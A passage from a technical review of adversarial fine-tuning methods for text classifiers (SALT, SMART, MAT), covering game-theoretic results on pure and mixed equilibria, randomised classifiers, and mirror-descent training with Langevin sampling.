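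Zuo and colleagues also varied the perturbation radius on German–English translation. As the radius rose from 0.01 to 0.5, SMART's score fell steadily, while SALT's stayed nearly constant over a wide range. They took this as evidence that unrolling lets a model withstand stronger perturbations. When they limited each coordinate of the perturbation instead of its total length, SALT scored about as well as before, but SMART became unstable. One or two ascent steps were enough for SALT to do well.

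The training settings suggest another explanation for SALT's flat curve. For German–English, the initial noise has a standard deviation of 0.0001 per coordinate, and the opponent takes one step with a learning rate of 0.0001. A sentence of 30 word pieces has about 15,400 embedding coordinates in a standard Transformer of this size, so the initial noise has a length of about 0.012. If the opponent uses the optimiser Adam, its first step changes each coordinate by at most about 0.0001, which adds at most about 0.012 to that length. With plain gradient ascent, reaching the main experiment's radius of 0.3 would require a gradient with a length in the thousands. With either method, the perturbation would normally stay far below the limit. If the radius experiment used the same settings, raising the limit from 0.1 to 0.5 would have made almost no difference to SALT's perturbations, and the stable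 score would be weak evidence of how SALT performs with stronger ones.

The small steps also limit the effect of the interaction term. Suppose the penalty near zero is $\tfrac12h\delta^2$, where the curvature $h$ depends on the parameters. After one plain ascent step of size $\eta$, the ratio of the interaction term to the penalty's part of the leader term is $2\eta h/(1+\eta h)$. With the German–English step size, the curvature would have to exceed about 500 for this ratio to reach a tenth. For English–Vietnamese, where SALT raised the score from 30.3 to 32.8, the step is ten times smaller, so the curvature would have to exceed about 5,000. Adam rescales the gradient, so this calculation does not directly apply to it, but Zuo and colleagues saw only marginal differences between the two optimisers.

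Unless the curvature is very high, SALT's perturbations in the English–Vietnamese experiment were mostly random noise, and some of the gain may come from making the model's output stable under noise. Another fine-tuning method, R3F, uses random noise instead of searching for a perturbation.

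## What has been proved about pure and mixed strategies

FreeLB, SMART and SALT train a single set of parameters against a single perturbation of each input. In matching pennies, a player who must show their coin first always loses, and several theorems address whether a single classifier is at a similar disadvantage. The answer depends on which classifiers the defender may use, how many labels the task has and whether the attacker is penalized for altering the input. Most of the theorems concern risk, the probability of an error, and risk under attack, the probability of an error after an attacker has altered the input.

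### Two classifiers and two attacks

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, give an example with data at three points on a line. Half of the data sit at 0 and have the label −1. A quarter sit at −1 and a quarter at +1, all with the label +1. The attacker can move any data point by at most 1.

The defender has two classifiers. Classifier L outputs "positive" only to the left of −1/2, and classifier R only to the right of 1/2. Each misclassifies one of the positive groups, so its risk without an attack is 1/4.

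The attacker can move both positive groups to 0, where L and R both answer "negative". This makes half of the data wrong whichever classifier the defender uses. The negative points are harder to attack. Moving them to −1 fools only L, and moving them to +1 fools only R. The total risk is therefore:

| | Negative points move to −1 | Negative points move to +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier L | 1 | 1/2 |
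| Classifier R | 1/2 | 1 |

If the defender commits to either classifier, the attacker picks the attack that fools it and the risk is 1. If the defender chooses L with probability $p$ and R otherwise, the risk is at most $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\max(p,1-p)$, which reaches its minimum of 3/4 at $p=1/2$. The attacker can guarantee a risk of at least 3/4 by choosing each attack with probability 1/2, so the two even mixtures form a Nash equilibrium. Subtracting 3/4 from every cell gives matching pennies with a stake of 1/4.

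The guarantee holds only if the attacker moves before the defender draws a classifier. An attacker who sees the draw raises the risk back to 1. An attacker who can retry does nearly as well, because each attempt on a negative point succeeds half the time, so five attempts with fresh draws produce at least one error with probability 31/32.

### When an equilibrium exists

John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, which covers the game in the table above. But a network's parameters and a perturbation of an embedding can each take infinitely many values, and infinite games may have no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies. One example is a game in which two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins. Whatever distribution one player uses, the other can name a number large enough to win almost every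 time, so no pair of distributions is an equilibrium.

Computers store numbers with finite precision, so the game is technically finite, but this is of little use. A BERT model with 110 million 16-bit parameters has $2^{1.76\text{ billion}}$ pure strategies, and Nash's theorem does not limit how many of them an equilibrium can mix. Approximate equilibria can mix far fewer. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, a mixture of about $\log n/\varepsilon^2$ pure strategies can reproduce the payoffs of any mixture to within $\varepsilon$ against $n$ opposing strategies.

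For infinite games, the usual tool is Irving Glicksberg's 1950 theorem, which guarantees a mixed equilibrium in a zero-sum game if both strategy sets are compact and the payoff is continuous. *DUEL* (2026), which trains two multimodal models against each other, relies on this theorem and argues that weight decay and gradient clipping implicitly keep the parameters in a compact set. Weight decay only discourages large weights, so a hard limit on their size would be a safer basis for the argument. Cross-entropy loss meets the continuity condition, but classification error does not because it jumps from 0 to 1 when an input crosses the decision boundary.

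Meunier and colleagues prove a result that allows for the jump. Let $\mu$ be a distribution over parameters, and let $Q$ be any data distribution that the attacker can produce by moving each example at most $\varepsilon$ without changing its label. Then

$$\inf_\mu\,\max_Q\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]\;=\;\max_Q\,\inf_\mu\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big].$$

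The left side is the risk when the defender commits first, and the right side is the risk when the attacker does. By the theorem, the difference between the two, called the duality gap, is zero. In the three-point game with pure strategies, the defender faces a risk of 1 if it moves first and 1/2 if it moves second. With mixed strategies, the risk is 3/4 in either order.

The loss must be nonnegative, bounded and upper semi-continuous in the input, meaning that it takes the higher value at a jump. Classification error meets these conditions if a score exactly on the boundary counts as an error. Because the attacker's set of distributions is compact, the parameter set does not have to be.

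Equal values do not guarantee that a best mixture exists, since the defender might only be able to approach the lowest risk without reaching it. In general, the theorem gives approximate equilibria, as close to exact as one likes. An exact equilibrium exists if the defender chooses among finitely many classifiers, or if the parameter set is compact and the loss is lower semi-continuous in the parameters, meaning that it takes the lower value at a jump. Cross-entropy is lower semi-continuous because it has no jumps, but classification error is not when boundary cases count as errors.

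These results do not show that the defender has to randomise. A pure strategy is a special case of a mixed one, so an equilibrium in mixed strategies may be pure. Meunier and colleagues also prove that the gap is zero for deterministic classifiers when the loss is convex in the parameters and the parameter set is convex, because averaging the parameters of several classifiers then gives one classifier whose loss on any input is no higher than their average loss. The logistic loss of a linear classifier is convex in its parameters, but the loss of a deep network is not, and averaging the parameters of two good networks can produce a bad one.

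### Deterministic classifiers that match a mixture

L and R come from the scores $-x-\tfrac12$ and $x-\tfrac12$, which average to $-\tfrac12$ everywhere. A classifier with that average as its score always answers −1. It gets every positive example wrong and every negative example right, wherever the attacker moves them, so its risk under attack is 1/2, compared with 3/4 for the even mixture. This is the lowest possible risk, because the attacker can move all the data to 0, where half the labels are positive and half negative. The even mixture was the best choice only because the defender was limited to L and R.

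Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, prove that something similar holds for every task with two labels. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that a randomised classifier answers "positive" on input $x$. For each threshold $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, define a deterministic classifier $h^\alpha$ that answers "positive" when $h(x)>\alpha$. If $R_\varepsilon$ is the risk under attacks of radius $\varepsilon$, then

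$$R_\varepsilon(h)\;\ge\;\int_0^1 R_\varepsilon(h^\alpha)\,d\alpha\;\ge\;\inf_\alpha R_\varepsilon(h^\alpha).$$

So the randomised classifier's risk is at least the average risk of its threshold classifiers, which means at least one of them has a risk no higher than the randomised classifier's. The randomised classifier's risk equals the average if $h$ is continuous or takes finitely many values.

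For the even mixture of L and R, $h(x)$ is 1/2 beyond ±1/2 and 0 in between. Any threshold below 1/2 gives a classifier that outputs "positive" at both ends, and its risk is 1 because the attacker can make every output wrong. A threshold of 1/2 or more gives a classifier that always outputs "negative", with a risk of 1/2. Each case covers half of the thresholds, so the average risk is 3/4.

| Classifier | Risk without attack | Risk under attack |
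|---|---|---|
| "Positive" at both ends | 0 | 1 |
| L or R alone | 1/4 | 1 |
| Even mixture of L and R | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Always "negative" | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The most robust classifier in the table is the least accurate on unaltered data, and the most accurate one has no robustness. The theorem guarantees a deterministic classifier that does as well under attack, but it does not cover accuracy on unaltered data.

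The threshold classifier may also lie outside the set that the defender can train. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues calculate exactly how much mixing helps within a fixed set. They define the "matching penny gap" of an example as the share of classifiers that the attacker can fool one at a time, minus the largest share it can fool with a single perturbation. The risk of a mixture is the average risk of its members minus the average gap. L and R each have a risk of 1 under attack. For each negative point, the attacker can fool both classifiers separately but only half of the mixture at once, so the gap is 1/2. For each positive point, a move to 0 fools both, so the gap is zero. Half of the data points are negative, so the average gap is 1/4 and the mixture's risk is $1-\tfrac14=\tfrac34$.

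A mixture beats the best single classifier in the set only if the average gap exceeds what the defender gives up by including weaker classifiers. Randomising over finitely many classifiers never helps if the set is closed under union and intersection, meaning that for any two of its classifiers, it also contains one that outputs "positive" when either does and one that outputs "positive" when both do. The set of linear classifiers does not have this property.

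For a finite mixture, the threshold classifier is a weighted vote of the members. A vote among ten networks takes ten forward passes per answer, while drawing one of the ten at random takes one. Randomising could therefore still be attractive as a way to get some of the robustness of a vote with less computation.

Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, describe another way to remove the randomness. They make $t$ random draws in advance, fix them for good and take a majority vote. This roughly preserves robustness if

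$$t=\frac{100}{\eta^2}\log\frac{|\mathcal{A}(x)|}{\delta},$$

where $|\mathcal{A}(x)|$ is the number of altered versions of $x$ that the attacker can choose from and $\delta$ is a small allowance for bad luck in the draws. The guarantee covers inputs on which the randomised classifier's worst-case error probability is below $\tfrac12-\eta$. If an attacker can choose among ten options for each word of a 20-word sentence, there are $10^{20}$ versions, and with $\eta=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$ the formula asks for about 500,000 draws. The bound is too loose to tell anyone how many networks to train. It does show that randomness is dispensable wherever the randomised classifier is right clearly more than half the time.

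### Three or more labels

With more than two labels, randomising can help even if the defender can choose from all possible classifiers. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, illustrate this with five equally likely examples arranged in a ring, each with its own label. The attacker can move each example anywhere within a given radius, and the region around each example overlaps only with those of its two neighbours. The attacker can move either of two neighbouring examples to the same point in their overlap, so no fixed answer there can be right for both.

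A deterministic classifier can therefore withstand every attack on at most two of the five examples, because any three include a pair of neighbours, so its risk is at least 3/5. A randomised classifier can choose each of the two labels with probability 1/2 wherever two regions overlap. It then classifies every example correctly with probability at least 1/2, and its risk is 1/2.

This cannot happen with two labels. Neighbours in the ring must have different labels, so a two-label ring alternates and has an even number of examples. A deterministic classifier can then protect half the examples by protecting every second one, and randomising adds nothing. Three labels are enough for a ring of five, for instance labelled 1, 2, 1, 2, 3. Many film-review tasks have two labels, but the inference problems in Adversarial NLI have three.

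An even smaller case has three examples whose regions overlap in pairs but have no point common to all three. A deterministic classifier can protect only one of them, so its risk is 2/3, while a randomised one again achieves 1/2. With Euclidean distance, this happens when the examples form an equilateral triangle with sides between about 1.73 and 2 times the radius. It cannot happen with the max norm, which SMART uses, because boxes with parallel sides that overlap in pairs always share a common point.

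For finite data sets, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that randomising can help only if the overlaps contain at least one of three structures. The first is a ring of four or more examples in which only neighbours overlap. The second is a group in which every pair of examples overlaps but no point is common to all of them. The third is the reverse of a ring, in which each example overlaps with all the others except its neighbours. None of these structures guarantees that randomising helps. For example, it does not help when the overlaps form a ring of four. They also construct data for which randomising lowers the risk by almost 1/2.

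In the rings and the triangle, the randomised classifier is right exactly half the time in the worst case. The guarantee from Ahmadi and colleagues also stops at one half, so the two results are consistent.

### An attacker who pays for its moves

In the three-point example, always answering "negative" and piling all the data up at 0 form an equilibrium in pure strategies. Neither player can gain by changing alone. But the attacker has moved the positive points for nothing, since the classifier was getting them wrong anyway. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, call an equilibrium of this kind trivial, and rule it out by charging the attacker for its moves. Their attacker maximises

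$$\text{risk}-\lambda\,\Omega,$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, and the cost $\Omega$ is either the share of points that the attacker moves or the average distance it moves them.

They prove that the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies under either penalty. The theorem assumes two labels, a classifier that takes the sign of a continuous function, and data in which both labels can occur anywhere in the input space. If the attacker is penalized for each point it moves, its best response is to move only the points close enough to the decision boundary to cross it. The strip just inside the positive side then contains only negative examples, so the defender's best response is to classify that strip as negative. This changes the boundary, so the old attack includes moves that no longer help, and the attacker responds with a new one.

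The assumption about the labels is necessary. If the two classes were more than twice the radius apart, a classifier could withstand every attack. The attacker would then avoid any penalty by leaving the inputs unchanged, and this pair of strategies would be a pure equilibrium.

Pinot and colleagues conclude that no deterministic defence is proof against every attack. Adversarial training against one attack always leaves the classifier vulnerable to a different one. A best deterministic classifier can still exist. The game in the table for L and R also has no pure equilibrium, but each classifier achieves the lowest guaranteed risk available to a pure strategy, which is 1.

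Their other theorem is that for any deterministic classifier $h_1$, some mixture beats it. The mixture uses $h_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise uses $h_2$, the best response to the optimal attack on $h_1$. When the attacker incurs a penalty $\lambda$ for each point it moves, any $\alpha$ below 1 that exceeds both $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ works. For example, if $\lambda=0.3$ and $\alpha=0.8$, an attacker facing $h_1$ alone gains $1-0.3=0.7$ from each point it can push across the boundary. Against the mixture, the same move fools only $h_1$ and gains $0.8-0.3=0.5$. The mixture also exposes new points, where an attack fools only $h_2$, but the attacker leaves them alone because moving them would yield $0.2-0.3=-0.1$.

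The mixture's advantage depends on the attacker's penalty for perturbing inputs. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, $\alpha$ must approach 1, and the mixture becomes indistinguishable from $h_1$. Without a penalty, the 2023 result of Gnecco Heredia and colleagues applies. The classifiers that Pinot and colleagues allow are closed under union and intersection, because the maximum or minimum of two continuous functions is also continuous. Finite mixtures of these classifiers therefore have no advantage. The two papers reach opposite conclusions about nearly the same classifiers because they assume different attackers. Projected gradient ascent, the attack used in most adversarial fine-tuning, limits the size of the perturbation but does not penalize it within that limit.

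### An equilibrium that alternating training misses

Even when a pure equilibrium exists, training may not find it. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) study a linear classifier whose input features are independent given the label. Feature $i$ has mean $\mu_i$ for positive examples and $-\mu_i$ for negative ones. The attacker can change each feature by up to $\varepsilon$. A feature with $|\mu_i| < \varepsilon$ is weak, because the attacker can reverse its average relation to the label.

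Let the players take turns, each giving a best response to the other's latest move. Take a weak feature with $\mu=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$:

1. The classifier gives the feature a positive weight, since it is higher for positive examples.
2. The attacker subtracts 0.02 from it in positive examples and adds 0.02 in negative ones. Its average for positive examples is now −0.01.
3. The classifier trains on the altered data and gives the feature a negative weight.
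4. The attacker reverses its shift, so the average for positive examples becomes 0.03. The classifier returns to a positive weight, and the cycle starts again.

Balcan and colleagues prove that the weights never settle down if there are enough weak features and the training penalises large weights strongly enough.

They also prove that the game has a pure equilibrium and that the classifier in it is unique. The attacker shifts each weak feature by exactly its average, here 0.01, so that the feature carries no information on average. The classifier then gives it zero weight and relies only on features that the attacker cannot reverse. Because no shift of a zero-weight feature does any harm, the attacker has no reason to choose a different one.

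The attacker in this equilibrium keeps shifting features that the classifier ignores. If it were penalized for perturbing inputs, it would stop, the weak features would become informative again, and the classifier would start to use them. This would explain the apparent contradiction with Pinot and colleagues, who found no pure equilibrium, and Balcan and colleagues give the same explanation. Their attacker perturbs inputs even when this does not change the prediction, as the attacker in standard adversarial training does.

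They demonstrated the effect on artificial data with one strong feature, which agreed with the label 70% of the time, and about 2,000 weak ones. Alternating best responses produced a classifier with 100% accuracy on unaltered data and 0% under attack. They compared this with training that writes the worst perturbation into the loss as a formula. For a linear classifier, the perturbation lowers the score for the correct label by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, so putting weight on a weak feature lowers the score by more than the feature raises it on average. That method reached 70% accuracy both on unaltered data and under attack.

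The failure comes from training the classifier to a best response while the perturbation stays fixed. Danskin's theorem justifies a small step with the perturbation fixed, but after a large step the perturbation is out of date. An experiment on classifying handwritten zeros and ones supports this reading. When the classifier took one gradient step per turn, the two methods had similar accuracy under attack. The alternating method's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points with two steps per turn and by almost 20 with three. FreeLB and SMART take one step per perturbation, so they are closer to the harmless case.

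Small steps do not guarantee convergence either. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the example of a game in which one player chooses $x$ to minimise $xy$ and the other chooses $y$ to maximise it, with an equilibrium at $x=y=0$. If the players take simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1, they circle this point, and their distance from it grows by about 64% over 100 steps. Zhong and colleagues' method, MAT, instead uses entropic mirror descent to search for an equilibrium in mixed strategies.

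### Different objectives for attacker and defender

All of these results treat the game as zero-sum. Robey and colleagues object that raising the cross-entropy loss need not cause a classification error, and this objection gets stronger as the number of classes grows.

This example repeats the earlier choice between two outputs with 1,000 classes instead of ten. In output A, the right class has a probability of 0.00101, one rival has 0.00099 and all the others have 0.001, so the answer is right even though the loss is $-\log 0.00101\approx6.90$. In output B, the right class has 0.49999 and a single rival has 0.50001, so the answer is wrong but the loss is only about 0.69. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore chooses A, which causes no error.

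How much room there is for this mistake depends on the number of classes, $K$. If the answer is wrong, the right class has a probability of at most 1/2, so the loss is at least $\log2\approx0.69$. If the answer is right, that class has a probability of at least $1/K$, so the loss is at most $\log K$. Between these limits, the loss alone does not determine whether the answer is right. With two classes, the limits coincide. With three, as in language inference, the range is only 0.69 to 1.10, and with 1,000 it is 0.69 to 6.91. The objection therefore matters little for most text classification tasks and much more for a model that predicts the next word from a large vocabulary.

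Robey and colleagues keep cross-entropy as the defender's loss but propose that the attacker maximise the negative margin, which is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the right one. If the scores are log-probabilities, the largest negative margin is about −0.01 for output A and slightly above zero for output B, so this attacker chooses B. They prove that maximising the margin over all wrong classes and all permitted perturbations finds an error whenever one exists. This requires a separate search for each wrong class, which means two searches for three classes and 999 for 1,000. The proof assumes that each search finds the exact maximum, which gradient ascent on a deep network does not guarantee.

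Theorems about zero-sum games no longer describe this kind of training. Meunier and colleagues' theorem does cover classification error directly, so the game the defender cares about still has approximate mixed equilibria. But an equilibrium for cross-entropy is not necessarily an equilibrium for classification error.

In Robey and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the most robust checkpoints trained with the new objective reached 44.3% accuracy under a strong attack, against 44.4% for standard adversarial training with the same number of search steps. The new objective did better by the end of training, when its accuracy was still 44.1% and that of standard training had fallen to 42.6%. Some methods for training chat models also give the attacker and defender separate objectives.

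### From the theorems to language models

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AT-Field*, point out that game-theoretic results on adversarial training rest on strong assumptions. The features inside a deep classifier depend on each other, unlike those in Balcan and colleagues' model, and there is no formula for the worst perturbation. The threshold classifier that matches a mixture exists as a function, but a BERT model of a given size may be unable to represent it, and fine-tuning may not find it even if the model can.

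The theorems that compare pure and mixed strategies assume that the attacker finds its exact best response, and those about the lowest possible risk assume that the defender does too. Meunier and colleagues note that finding the worst attack on a mixture is usually NP-hard, so an efficient method for every case is unlikely to exist. Their guarantee for learning the mixture's weights assumes that nearly worst attacks are available in every round. Even then, with two fixed classifiers and a loss between 0 and 1, it takes 80,000 rounds to guarantee that the risk exceeds the best mixture's by at most 0.01 plus twice the error in the supplied attacks. Fine-tuning usually makes only a few passes through the data, with one or a few ascent steps at a time, and it also has to train the classifiers.

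Randomising over all possible classifiers can help only if the attacker can move examples with different labels to the same point. SMART perturbs embeddings, and its radius is normally far too small to do this to texts that contain different words. At such a small radius, some deterministic classifier has zero risk under attack on the training data, unless the same text appears with two labels. These theorems then give no reason to randomise, apart from the limits of what a particular network can represent.

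These results also give no reason to expect better accuracy on unaltered text. Without an attacker, the risk of a classifier drawn at random from a mixture is the average risk of the classifiers in it, so the best of them does at least as well alone. Meunier and colleagues prove that, over the whole set of classifiers, randomising does not change the lowest achievable risk when there is no attacker. If training with mixed strategies raises scores on unaltered text, the cause must be something else, such as less overfitting.

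## MAT, a fine-tuning method based on mixed strategies

Mixed-strategy Adversarial Training (MAT) is Zhong and colleagues' attempt to let both players randomise during fine-tuning. They adapted it from a method for training image generators, which comes with a proof that the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium. That proof concerns probability distributions over all possible parameters and perturbations, whereas MAT keeps one parameter vector and one perturbation per text. The proof therefore does not cover MAT, which in practice is closer to SMART than its derivation suggests.

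### From image generators to language models

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator that turns random numbers into images and a discriminator that scores how real an image looks. Training normally searches for one good parameter vector for each network, which is called a pure strategy. Hsieh, Liu and Cevher (2018) point out in *Finding Mixed Nash Equilibria of Generative Adversarial Networks* that an equilibrium in pure strategies might not exist, and search instead for an equilibrium between two distributions over parameter vectors.

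Zhong and colleagues replace the generator and discriminator with a model and its perturbations. Let $\mu$ be a distribution over parameters $\theta$, and $\nu$ a distribution over perturbations $\delta$. The payoff their derivation uses is

$$G(\mu,\nu)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\nu}\big[L(\theta)+\lambda R(\theta,\delta)\big],$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss on unaltered text and $R$ is the same smoothness penalty as in SMART. The model minimises $G$ and the opponent maximises it.

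A deep network's loss is a complicated function of its parameters, but $G$ is linear in each player's distribution. For example, if $\mu$ is an equal mixture of two distributions, $G$ is the average of their two payoffs. The payoff of a finite game is also linear in each player's probabilities, so Hsieh and colleagues could extend a classical algorithm for finite games to distributions over continuous parameters.

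### Entropic mirror descent

The algorithm is entropic mirror descent. For a player with a finite number of strategies, where strategy $i$ has probability $p_i$ and loss $\ell_i$, each step with step size $\eta$ changes the probabilities to

$$p_i'=\frac{p_i\,e^{-\eta\ell_i}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{-\eta\ell_j}}.$$

This distribution minimises the expected loss plus $1/\eta$ times the relative entropy $\mathrm{KL}(p'\|p)$, so the player moves towards better strategies while staying close to its current mixture.

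The game between classifiers L and R from the previous section gives an example. Suppose the defender starts with even weights and the attacker moves the negative points to $+1$, so that L has a loss of 1/2 and R a loss of 1. With a step size of 1, the update is:

| Classifier | Old weight | Loss | Old weight × $e^{-\text{loss}}$ | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.303 | 0.62 |
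| R | 0.5 | 1 | 0.184 | 0.38 |

The attacker makes the same kind of update with the sign reversed, giving more weight to attacks that cause more loss.

If both players repeat this, their current strategies do not settle at the equilibrium. Suppose the defender starts from the new weights, the attacker starts from an even mixture, and both use a step size of 1. The attacker shifts towards the attack that hurts L, and the defender responds by shifting to R. By the fifteenth round, L's weight has fallen to 0.32, which is further from its equilibrium value of 0.5 than it was at the start. But L's average weight over the fifteen rounds is 0.48, close to equilibrium.

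### Why the averages converge

The proof that the averages converge uses regret, a player's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed strategy against the same opposing moves. *Alternating Mirror Descent for Constrained Min-Max Games* (2022) explains that if both players' average regret goes to zero, their average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, the two average regrets add up to the total the players could gain by switching from their average strategies to best responses.

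Let $D_0$ be the relative entropy between the equilibrium and the starting distributions, summed over the two players, and let $M$ be a limit on the size of the losses. Hsieh and colleagues show that after $T$ rounds, the payoff of the average strategies differs from the equilibrium payoff by at most

$$\frac{D_0}{\eta T}+\frac{\eta M^2}{4}.$$

Reducing the step size increases the first term, because the players take longer to leave their starting distributions, while raising it increases the second, because each round changes their distributions too much. The error bound is smallest at $\eta=\frac{2}{M}\sqrt{D_0/T}$, where it equals $M\sqrt{D_0/T}$. Cutting this bound to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds.

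For two players who each start with even weights on two strategies, $D_0$ is at most $2\log 2\approx1.39$, so if $M=1$, about 13,900 rounds guarantee an error below 0.01. The bound is much less useful for a language model. If the equilibrium occupies a region one tenth as wide as the starting distribution in each of BERT's 110 million parameters, $D_0$ is about 250 million, and guaranteeing an error below even 0.1 takes about 25 billion rounds. If the equilibrium gives positive probability to any single parameter vector, its relative entropy to a smooth starting distribution is infinite, so the bound provides no guarantee.

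Hsieh and colleagues also analyse a variant, Mirror-Prox, in which each player makes a trial move before its real one. With exact derivatives, its error shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt T$.

In these results both players update at the same time, whereas MAT updates the perturbation first and then trains the model on it. *Mirror Descent-Ascent for mean-field min-max problems* (Lascu, Majka and Szpruch, 2024) proves that alternating updates can help. Under its smoothness conditions, the bound on the error after $N$ rounds shrinks in proportion to $N^{-2/3}$ with alternating updates and $N^{-1/2}$ with simultaneous ones. Cutting the alternating bound to a tenth takes about 32 times as many rounds. The theorem, like that of Hsieh and colleagues, applies to updates to whole distributions.

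### From distributions to samples

A computer cannot store a probability for every possible setting of 110 million parameters. But repeated mirror-descent steps have a simple result. Each step multiplies the density by $e^{-\eta h}$, where $h$ is the loss in that round, so the losses add up in the exponent. With a uniform starting distribution and a step size of 1, the model's distribution in round $T$ is

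$$\mu_T(\theta)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(-\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}h^t_\mu(\theta)\Big),\qquad h^t_\mu(\theta)=L(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\nu_t}R(\theta,\delta).$$

Model parameters that have done well against all earlier perturbations get a high probability. The opponent's distribution has the same form but with a plus sign, and its sum contains $\lambda R$ averaged over the models of each past round.

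The formula depends on $\mu_1$ being uniform. Mirror descent only multiplies probabilities, so a strategy that starts with zero probability always keeps zero probability. If $\mu_1$ put all its probability on the pretrained parameters, fine-tuning would never change them. MAT instead keeps $\mu_1$ uniform and starts a sampler at the pretrained parameters.

The sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011. To draw from a density proportional to $e^{-h(z)}$, it repeats

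$$z\;\leftarrow\;z-\gamma\nabla h(z)+\sqrt{2\gamma}\,\epsilon\,\xi,$$

where $\gamma$ is the step size, $\xi$ is fresh standard normal noise and $\epsilon$ sets the noise level. Without noise, this is gradient descent and ends at a minimum of $h$. With noise, $z$ keeps wandering, and for small steps it spends time in each region roughly in proportion to $e^{-h/\epsilon^2}$. Only $\epsilon=1$ gives the intended density. For $h(z)=z^2/2$, the samples form a bell curve with a standard deviation of $\epsilon$, so a low noise level turns the sampler into an optimiser that barely moves once it reaches the minimum.

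Hsieh and colleagues started with low noise levels in their experiments ($\epsilon=0.01$ for artificial data, 0.001 for handwritten digits and 0.000001 for photographs of bedrooms) and reduced them during training.

Their full algorithm also needs samples from every earlier round, because all of those rounds appear in the exponent. It stores the samples and evaluates new gradients at each of them, so total computation grows with $T^2$. They call this resource-intensive and propose a shortcut, Mirror-GAN, which represents each distribution by the mean of its samples. Under their schedule, Mirror-GAN takes one Langevin step per round for roughly the first 69,000 rounds, so for most of that time it amounts to slightly noisy gradient training with some averaging.

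Hsieh and colleagues evaluated Mirror-GAN visually because they distrusted the available numerical scores. On artificial data with 25 clusters, it reproduced the spread of the clusters better than the optimiser Adam. On bedroom images, its pictures looked better than RMSProp's, while Adam's had degenerated into noise. All the methods did about equally well on handwritten digits. Mirror-GAN's noise in the bedroom experiment was so low that it can hardly explain the improvement over RMSProp.

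### MAT's practical algorithm

MAT's pseudocode closely follows Mirror-GAN. Each round $t$ starts from parameters $\theta_t$ and works as follows:

1. Choose a starting perturbation $\delta$ and set its running average $\bar\delta$ to the same value.
2. Take a noisy ascent step on the smoothness penalty, $\delta\leftarrow\delta+\gamma\nabla_\delta\lambda R(\bar\theta,\delta)+\sqrt{2\gamma}\,\epsilon\,\xi$.
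3. Update the average, $\bar\delta\leftarrow\beta\bar\delta+(1-\beta)\delta$. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been $K$ ascent steps.
4. Set both $\theta$ and its running average $\bar\theta$ to $\theta_t$.
5. Take a noisy descent step on the whole objective, $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\gamma\nabla_\theta[L(\theta)+\lambda R(\theta,\bar\delta)]+\sqrt{2\gamma}\,\epsilon\,\xi$.
6. Update the average, $\bar\theta\leftarrow\beta\bar\theta+(1-\beta)\theta$. Repeat steps 5 and 6 until there have been $K$ descent steps.
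7. Set $\theta_{t+1}=\beta\theta_t+(1-\beta)\bar\theta$.

After the last round, MAT returns $\theta_T$. The pseudocode uses $\bar\theta$ in step 2 before setting it in step 4, so the value in step 2 presumably comes from the previous round or from $\theta_t$.

Zhong and colleagues searched over values of $K$ from 5 to 30, $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.9, $\gamma$ from 0.00001 to 0.00005 and $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5. They also tried versions of the sampler that rescale the gradient as RMSProp and Adam do. They give no value for the noise level $\epsilon$.

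The averaging in steps 6 and 7 can cancel most of the model's movement. Suppose the gradient stays the same throughout a round and the noise is negligible. With $K=10$ and $\beta=0.9$, the ten descent steps move the parameters by only 0.41 times the length of a single step. With $\beta=0.1$, they move them by 8.9 steps. (Hsieh and colleagues also set $\beta$ to 0.9, but they multiply the new sample by $\beta$ where MAT multiplies the old average, so their setting corresponds to 0.1 in MAT.)

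With $K=10$, each round needs 20 backward passes, compared with one for ordinary fine-tuning and two for a smoothness penalty with one ascent step. Some of MAT's effect could therefore come from extra updates or from averaging parameters. Testing the mixed-strategy explanation would require comparing MAT with a pure-strategy method that uses the same number of updates and the same averaging.

The simplest case shows how close the two kinds of method are. With $K=1$ and no noise, step 7 reduces to

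$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-(1-\beta)^2\gamma\,\nabla_\theta\big[L(\theta_t)+\lambda R(\theta_t,\bar\delta)\big].$$

This is plain gradient descent on SMART's loss and smoothness penalty, with a smaller learning rate and without SMART's proximal term.

### A misplaced maximum

The objective that Zhong and colleagues print differs from the payoff in their derivation. It is

$$\min_\mu\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\Big[\max_\nu\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\nu}\big[L(\theta)+\lambda R(\theta,\delta)\big]\Big].$$

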